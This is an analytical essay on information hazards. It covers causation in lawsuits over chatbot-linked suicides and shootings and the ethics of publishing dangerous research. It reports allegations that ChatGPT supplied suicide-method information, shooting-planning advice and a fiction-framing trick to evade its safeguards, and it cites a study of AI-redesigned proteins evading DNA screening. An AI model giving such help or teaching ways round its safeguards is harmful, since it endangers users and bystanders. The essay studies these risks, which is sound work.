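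Moniz chose the point at which it was clearest what would have happened without Carter's words. Roy had tried to kill himself before and might have killed himself another day without Carter. But criminal law treats shortening a life as causing a death, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he would have lived for years. The evidence about the phone call was weaker. Nobody had recorded the call, and prosecutors relied mainly on a message Carter sent to a friend about two months later describing it.

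Carter's position was also very different from a publisher's. She knew Roy, knew what he was doing at that moment and wanted him to continue. Her crucial words were a command and gave Roy no new facts. Bostrom excludes commands from his definition. Minnesota's highest court made a similar distinction in 2014, when it struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it, which can include giving someone instructions.

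### What the result of a case can prove

Many lawsuits end before anyone examines the evidence. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge normally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to support a legal claim. Neither a dismissal nor a refusal to dismiss therefore shows whether the words caused the injury.

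A settlement is even weaker evidence that words caused an injury. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing $50 million at trial, and that the trial would cost it another $5 million. Its expected cost is $10 million, so it has a financial reason to settle for $8 million even if it is confident that it did nothing wrong. It may also want to avoid publicity or keep its documents private. Because Paladin settled, no jury decided whether *Hit Man* had contributed to the murders.

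A verdict against a speaker is better evidence, because jurors have heard both sides and must usually decide that the words were a cause. But they judge a single case in hindsight, usually without any group data to check against the doubling threshold. A verdict in the speaker's favor is often ambiguous, since jurors may have doubted the causal link or may only have thought that the speaker behaved reasonably. An appeal may also leave causation unresolved. The judges in *Herceg* overturned the verdict because of the incitement standard, without finding another explanation for the boy's death.

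### Claims against chatbot companies

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to psychological harm, injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Many combine two claims that need different evidence.

One claim against a chatbot company is that the chatbot's answers helped or encouraged someone to do harm. To test it, a court has to imagine the same person receiving a refusal or a better answer. The second claim is that the company knew, or should have known, that someone was in danger and failed to warn anyone. To test this, the court has to imagine the same conversations followed by a call to the police or a parent. The second claim concerns information the company kept to itself and could succeed even if every answer had been useless to the attacker, so it provides no evidence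 that the chatbot's answers were an information hazard.

A chatbot's words are more like Carter's than like a magazine article, because it replies to one person's questions. But the people at the company may not know what it has written, so intent is much harder to prove than it was against Carter or Paladin.

Some governments have sued without trying to prove individual injuries. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite suicides and violence as examples. They might win by showing that the company misled parents, but that would not establish that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

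### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, including one shortly before his death. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She alleged that the company designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it, and that a chatbot encouraged her son in his last moments. Garcia (2025) objected in Senate testimony to chatbot memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her claim mostly concerned his relationship with the chatbots rather than facts he could have looked up elsewhere.

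Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, a commentary on the decision, overstates the ruling in its title. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction close to the one in *Winter*. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The courts therefore never decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

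*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about information. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege a failure to intervene. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

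OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it.

His history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but it is not decisive, because a harmful conversation is also most likely to affect people with such a history. The 100 referrals show that many of the answers were appropriate, but also that OpenAI's system had repeatedly detected a danger, which supports the claim that the company should have done more.

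In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Adam's father had opposed coordination, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordinating the cases saves time but does not decide whether the claims are right.

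Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Daily Journal (2026) describes a state case about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case because the state court might not resolve everything in it. Although both cases concern the same set of conversations, a jury could reasonably answer the two causal questions differently. If ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions about his mother, that might explain her death better than his.

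### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. He wounded six more according to Fortune (2026), or five according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* (2026). The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had pleaded not guilty by the time Vandana Joshi, a victim's widow, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

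Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. They have access to evidence that outsiders lack, but these are still allegations. According to News4JAX (2026), Joshi's suit further alleges that ChatGPT identified guns from his photographs, explained how to use them, discussed how many deaths would attract national news coverage and reinforced his beliefs. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to flag the conversations for a person to review.

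If the allegations about the answers are true, they are good evidence that he used ChatGPT to plan, but they don't yet show that the answers made a difference. A student at the university would probably know when its student union was busy, and basic information about guns is easy to find. The advice might still have made the attack deadlier. The discussion of news coverage may matter more, because it could have influenced his motive.

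OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In its request to dismiss the case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If he never stated his plan, that is a strong reply to the failure-to-warn claim. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the answers helped him, because a company might foresee that somebody would misuse such answers without being able to identify that person. Joshi has responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Survivors have also sued, including Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

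### Tumbler Ridge

Much more is known about what OpenAI knew before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI accepts that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and did not tell the police, and that she opened another account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

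Who decided against calling the police is in dispute. The claimants allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling them and that senior leaders overruled the staff. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the allegation that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision. It also reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer emphatically denied that Lehane was involved. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

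British Columbia's government has also sued, claiming that a warning would have averted the shooting, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). This is plausible but far from certain. The police would have needed grounds to act on conversations alone, and their actions would have had to keep her from attacking for about eight months. A court would need evidence about which guns she could get in June 2025 and what the police usually did after similar warnings. Altman's apology isn't such evidence, because someone can regret not giving a warning without knowing whether it would have worked.

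The evidence that ChatGPT's answers helped is newer. In two articles that autumn, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fictional, and had advised her on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The second article relied on several unnamed sources. Even if the reports are accurate, the advice about the device contributed to the deaths only if it affected what she did that day, for example because she used the device or became more confident that an attack would succeed.

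OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, partly because they involved local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Failures in those areas would not by themselves clear OpenAI. In November, the company asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

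The free-speech argument is a defense to the claim that ChatGPT's words helped Van Rootselaar. It has much less bearing on the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, because that claim is about the company's silence. To support the failure-to-warn claim, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Whether to extend the rule is a policy question, and the court could decide it either way without deciding whether a warning would have saved anyone.

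On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered most of them released on 8 December, but withheld those about weapons and explosives at the claimants' request. The public will be able to read much of what OpenAI's reviewers might have acted on. The practical advice matters most to the claim that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar, but it will stay private because others might use it.

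## How well can the danger be judged before publication?

The decision to keep some of the Tumbler Ridge conversations private depends on a prediction about what strangers would do with them. Researchers and journal editors make similar predictions about unpublished work, and few learn whether they were right. But they can divide each prediction into smaller questions, some of which they can check.

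### Who gains from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the fullest set of such questions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether a disclosure would help people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them. They leave out accidents and the general benefits of open science, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

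How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession), since they might discover it independently or get it from another attacker who did. It also depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, and on how much else they would need to apply it. Knowledge meant for defence can also be useful in an attack. For example, a description of a detection system may show an attacker how to avoid it.

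Defenders might also discover the knowledge without the publication, or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it would spread. A public warning achieves little if the misuse is already obvious to everyone.

As with bomb manuals, moderately skilled attackers gain the most from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of expert attackers would discover a method themselves and 95% could use it if they read about it. Publication then adds 5 percentage points. If no beginners would discover it and 2% could use it after reading about it, publication adds 2 points. But if 10% of moderately skilled attackers would discover it and 60% could use it after reading about it, publication adds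 50 points.

The zone is wider for some kinds of information. It extends down to people with almost no skill when the information is ready-made attack software, and up to very capable teams when it is an insight that only a few of the world's best scientists could have had. A single AI paper may extend it both ways, because its ideas help strong researchers, its code helps weaker ones, and the trained model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train their own. The publisher can therefore change who benefits by leaving out one of these parts.

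### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard both this argument and the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. If five groups have the same dangerous result and each publishes because the others might, the result will come out even if all five wanted to keep it secret.

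This is a good rule for a journal or a funder, which can set a policy for many researchers at once. It is less convincing for a single researcher whose rivals haven't agreed to follow it. If a rival will publish the same information in March whatever she does, withholding her own paper can protect people only until then.

But she will rarely be so sure. If each of four other groups has an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is only 34%. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders know about the problem and use the time. So the prospect of a rival paper should count only in proportion to its likelihood, and only for the period after it would appear.

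The argument about existing literature is harder to dismiss, because those papers are already public. Lewis and colleagues do take them into account, and treat information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. But a field can become dangerous through many papers that each add very little, which Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) call the "slow drip problem" in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. A sensible compromise would be for funders to judge a whole line of research before it starts, and for editors to judge each finished paper by what it adds.

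### The hardest missing piece

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing the hardest piece to find helps an attacker most, and any one piece is less dangerous while many others are missing.

Suppose an attack requires four pieces of knowledge, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of the first three but only a 10% chance of finding the fourth. If these chances are independent, he has about a 7% chance of finding all four. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises this to 8%, while publishing the hard one raises it to 73%. But if he has no chance of finding one of the other three, publishing the hard piece makes no difference for now.

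The hardest piece may be a technique with many ordinary uses, or a practical skill that papers rarely describe. With the drug MTA, the hardest piece seems to have been choosing the molecule. Lewis and colleagues also advise special care with information that can make up for something attackers lack, such as money or trained staff.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in *Bioinfohazards*, recommend considering future technology as well. They give the example of the smallpox genome. When scientists put it online, it was not especially dangerous, because nobody could yet build an organism from a sequence. It became more dangerous as making DNA became cheaper.

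Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. That is reasonable for a possible pandemic. But they also say that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable, and excessive caution can stop anyone from obtaining it.

### A decision that depends on the defence

Suppose a laboratory discovers by accident how to make a toxin resist the only antidote. An attack with the altered toxin would kill 1,000 people. Each year there is a 1% chance that somebody will work out the method and attack, and publication would raise this to 3%. Other laboratories will look for a new antidote only if they learn of the problem. If one is possible, they could have it ready a year after learning of the problem, and it would save 90% of the victims.

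All these numbers are invented. They give the following expected deaths over ten years:

| Decision | If a new antidote is possible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 100 | 100 |
| Publish | 57 | 300 |
| Tell only the antidote laboratories | 19 | 100 |

If an antidote is possible, publication leads to 30 expected deaths in the first year and 27 over the other nine, fewer in total than if the laboratory stays silent. If no antidote is possible, publication triples the expected deaths. A laboratory that had to choose between silence and publication should publish only if it thought the chance that an antidote is possible was above about 82%.

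The antidote also has to reach the victims. If only half of them were treated at hospitals that stocked it, publication would lead to about 179 expected deaths, and silence would be better again. Telling only the antidote laboratories gives the best result in the table, but that result assumes the discoverers know whom to tell and nobody leaks the secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which the remedy was hard to spread. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of abandoning master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where a patch can reach users over the internet, but locks have to be physically replaced. Nuclear research is a more extreme example, since a centrifuge design doesn't help a country build a better bunker.

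They think AI research will often be closer to the locks than to software. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and society can't change that habit as easily as a company can patch software. Software that detects fake speech or text might help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it.

### The unilateralist's curse

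Even if most researchers judge a danger correctly, one mistaken group can publish for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. Suppose publication would be a mistake, and each of *N* groups has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one group publishes is

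1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging dangerous information safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten groups it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

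The formula overstates the problem if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, as they might, since researchers in one field read the same papers and talk to each other. If all five groups were always right or wrong together, the chance of publication would stay at 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their reasoning before anyone acts, or accept a majority vote. They suggest that a group that can't consult the others ask whether it would still want to publish if it knew everyone else had decided not to. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974 by pausing research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

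People sometimes act on their own even after officials refuse permission. Crawford and colleagues cite a rabbit-killing virus that began spreading in New Zealand in 1997, after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission as an objection to the rule. The objection is strongest for leaks about official misconduct, because the people with access may have their own reasons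 for silence, and much weaker for the technical details of a virus.

The curse also works in reverse. If a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic person can block it.

### The botulinum toxin that was less dangerous than feared

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and the team reported that no available antitoxin could neutralise this one. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them omit the toxin's genetic sequence. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There’s a New Breed of Botulism*, the microbiologist David Relman warned in an accompanying editorial that misuse of the toxin could cause unusually severe and widespread harm.

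NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that federal officials had not recommended withholding the sequence. They wanted the bacterium itself so they could test treatments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that by December 2014, CDC scientists had found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice.

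Withholding the sequence only partly caused the delay. The CDC mainly needed the bacterium for its tests, while the missing sequence hindered outside researchers more. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin told NPR that his laboratory could have used the genetic material to make and study the toxin. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis worldwide. If the toxin had resisted every existing antitoxin, the secrecy would have delayed work on a new one.

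One of the journal's reviewers agreed with Arnon that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought withholding it would leave the paper with little value for public health. The reviewer suggested publishing everything a year or two later, once there were countermeasures.

Arnon's team had overestimated the danger, but the later reassurance also needs qualifying. Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, report in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) that neutralising this toxin takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising an ordinary type. They calculate that one vial might not be enough for some patients.

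Secrecy can also hide careless work. Crawford and colleagues point out that scientists who don't know a microbe is dangerous may handle it without enough protection, and that nobody can object to an experiment they haven't heard of. In the early 1970s, graduate student Janet Mertz told other students about her laboratory's plan to combine DNA from a virus and a bacterium. Another scientist heard about it and warned her supervisor that the virus could cause tumours in animals, a risk the laboratory had not fully considered.

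### Mousepox and bird flu

The botulinum case is unusual because scientists eventually tested the warning. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a study of an altered mousepox virus. The virus killed every ordinary mouse, vaccinated or not, and 60% of the genetically resistant ones, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way.

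Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government favoured publishing the paper largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later thought the paper had been useful because it showed that vaccination might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

An attacker would first need the smallpox virus, which no longer exists in nature. The lack of a known attack in 25 years is therefore very weak evidence about how much harm someone who had obtained the virus could do with the result.

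Experts also disagreed about whether to publish two papers on bird flu in full. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made H5N1 influenza spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that an American advisory board first recommended removing sensitive details from the teams' papers. In March 2012, it recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

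Supporters expected the papers to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. *Gain-of-Function Research* sets out the critics' doubts: a natural pandemic strain might have different mutations, surveillance might be too weak to catch it in time, and manufacturers might not stockpile a vaccine. There is no public evidence of misuse, but the size of the benefit is disputed. The board divided 12 to 6 after months of debate, so it can't have had a reliable way to measure either the danger or the benefit.

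### GPT-2 and the war logs

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

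OpenAI probably overestimated what people could do with GPT-2, which wrote much less convincingly than its successors. In 2024, the company reported five covert influence campaigns that had used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against judging GPT-2 in isolation. Critics had said its output was too hard to direct for propaganda, but other researchers were already solving that problem. The case provides little evidence about physical injury, which was not the main fear.

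People feared that the WikiLeaks war logs would lead to deaths much more directly. In 2010, WikiLeaks published about 75,000 American military reports from Afghanistan, and then almost 400,000 from Iraq. Some of the Afghan reports named people who had helped American forces, and a Taliban spokesman said the group would look for informers in them. Admiral Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking American officer, said WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands.

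Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general, had led the Pentagon's review of the damage after the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked the files. He testified at her sentencing in July 2013 that the Taliban had killed an Afghan man and linked him to the leak. He then acknowledged that the man's name was not in the published files, and the judge disregarded that part of his testimony. Carr gave no other example of a reprisal killing.

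His testimony is good evidence that American investigators had not found the deaths Mullen feared, although they had strong reasons to look, but it does not show that there were none. At a London hearing in 2020 on extraditing Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lawyers for the US government said officials had warned people at risk and moved some of them. They also said that some sources had later disappeared, but that they could not prove the leak was the cause. If the warnings saved lives, publication was dangerous even though nobody can identify a victim.

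### How much should a quiet decade reassure anyone?

A lack of known harm is weak evidence of safety when harm would be rare, slow or hard to detect. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that a technique nobody has misused may be years from misuse, or may be misused as soon as someone releases an easy-to-use program for it. Their example is Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, which had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product. They use the term "access ratchet" for the fact that nobody can withdraw such a product once it is widely available.

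Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper is dangerous, and that a dangerous paper would have a 10% chance of leading to a known attack within ten years. If ten years pass without one, the probability that the paper is dangerous falls only to 47%. If a dangerous paper instead had a 90% chance of leading to a known attack in that time, the probability would fall to 9%.

An untested warning can be almost as uninformative. If experts warn about 90% of dangerous findings but also about 60% of harmless ones, a warning raises a 50% probability of danger only to 60%. Experts may warn too readily because they expect more blame for missing a disaster than for delaying a paper. A test that could have shown either danger or safety, such as the CDC's experiment with mice or an uplift trial, is more informative than another opinion.

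### Sharing with some people

Researchers and editors can share dangerous information with a limited group, but the rules have often made this difficult. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* says that a 1985 American directive left fundamental research either open or classified. Editors faced with dangerous virus papers therefore almost always published them in full. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the original plan for the H5N1 papers was to give authorised researchers the methods left out of the published versions, but this plan ended when the advisory board changed its mind.

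Paul Keim, a former chair of that board, proposed a similar arrangement after the botulinum dispute. CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* reports his view that the California team could have shared the sequence confidentially under written agreements. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that the restriction could have an expiry date. Either measure would make it harder for scientists to use security as an excuse for holding back their rivals.

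The danger can also be judged before the experiment, when there are no results to conceal. A 2012 American policy, described by Epstein, required extra review of federally funded work if it used any of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. The policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments, but mousepox was not on the list. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research required that any enhanced virus be one that could arise naturally. Epstein criticises a broader 2024 policy for dropping this requirement, because a virus that could not arise naturally could threaten people only if someone made it.

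In 2026, a new American policy replaced the list with a much broader rule. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that it seems to cover all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, who wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* with Lewis, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects officials had already suspended concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. A broad rule can stop research that was never likely to cause a catastrophe, though a short list misses surprises like the mousepox result.

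The most developed recent attempt at limited sharing involved AI-designed proteins. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they had told suppliers and government bodies in confidence and helped to update the software. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

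The researchers published the general finding but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking and why, and applies stricter conditions to the more dangerous material. Other scientists can therefore test the work, which they could not easily do with the botulinum toxin. This arrangement suits a problem with a usable defence and a fairly small number of DNA suppliers, but it does not protect against suppliers that do not screen their orders. The organisation might also approve a dishonest applicant without ever finding out.
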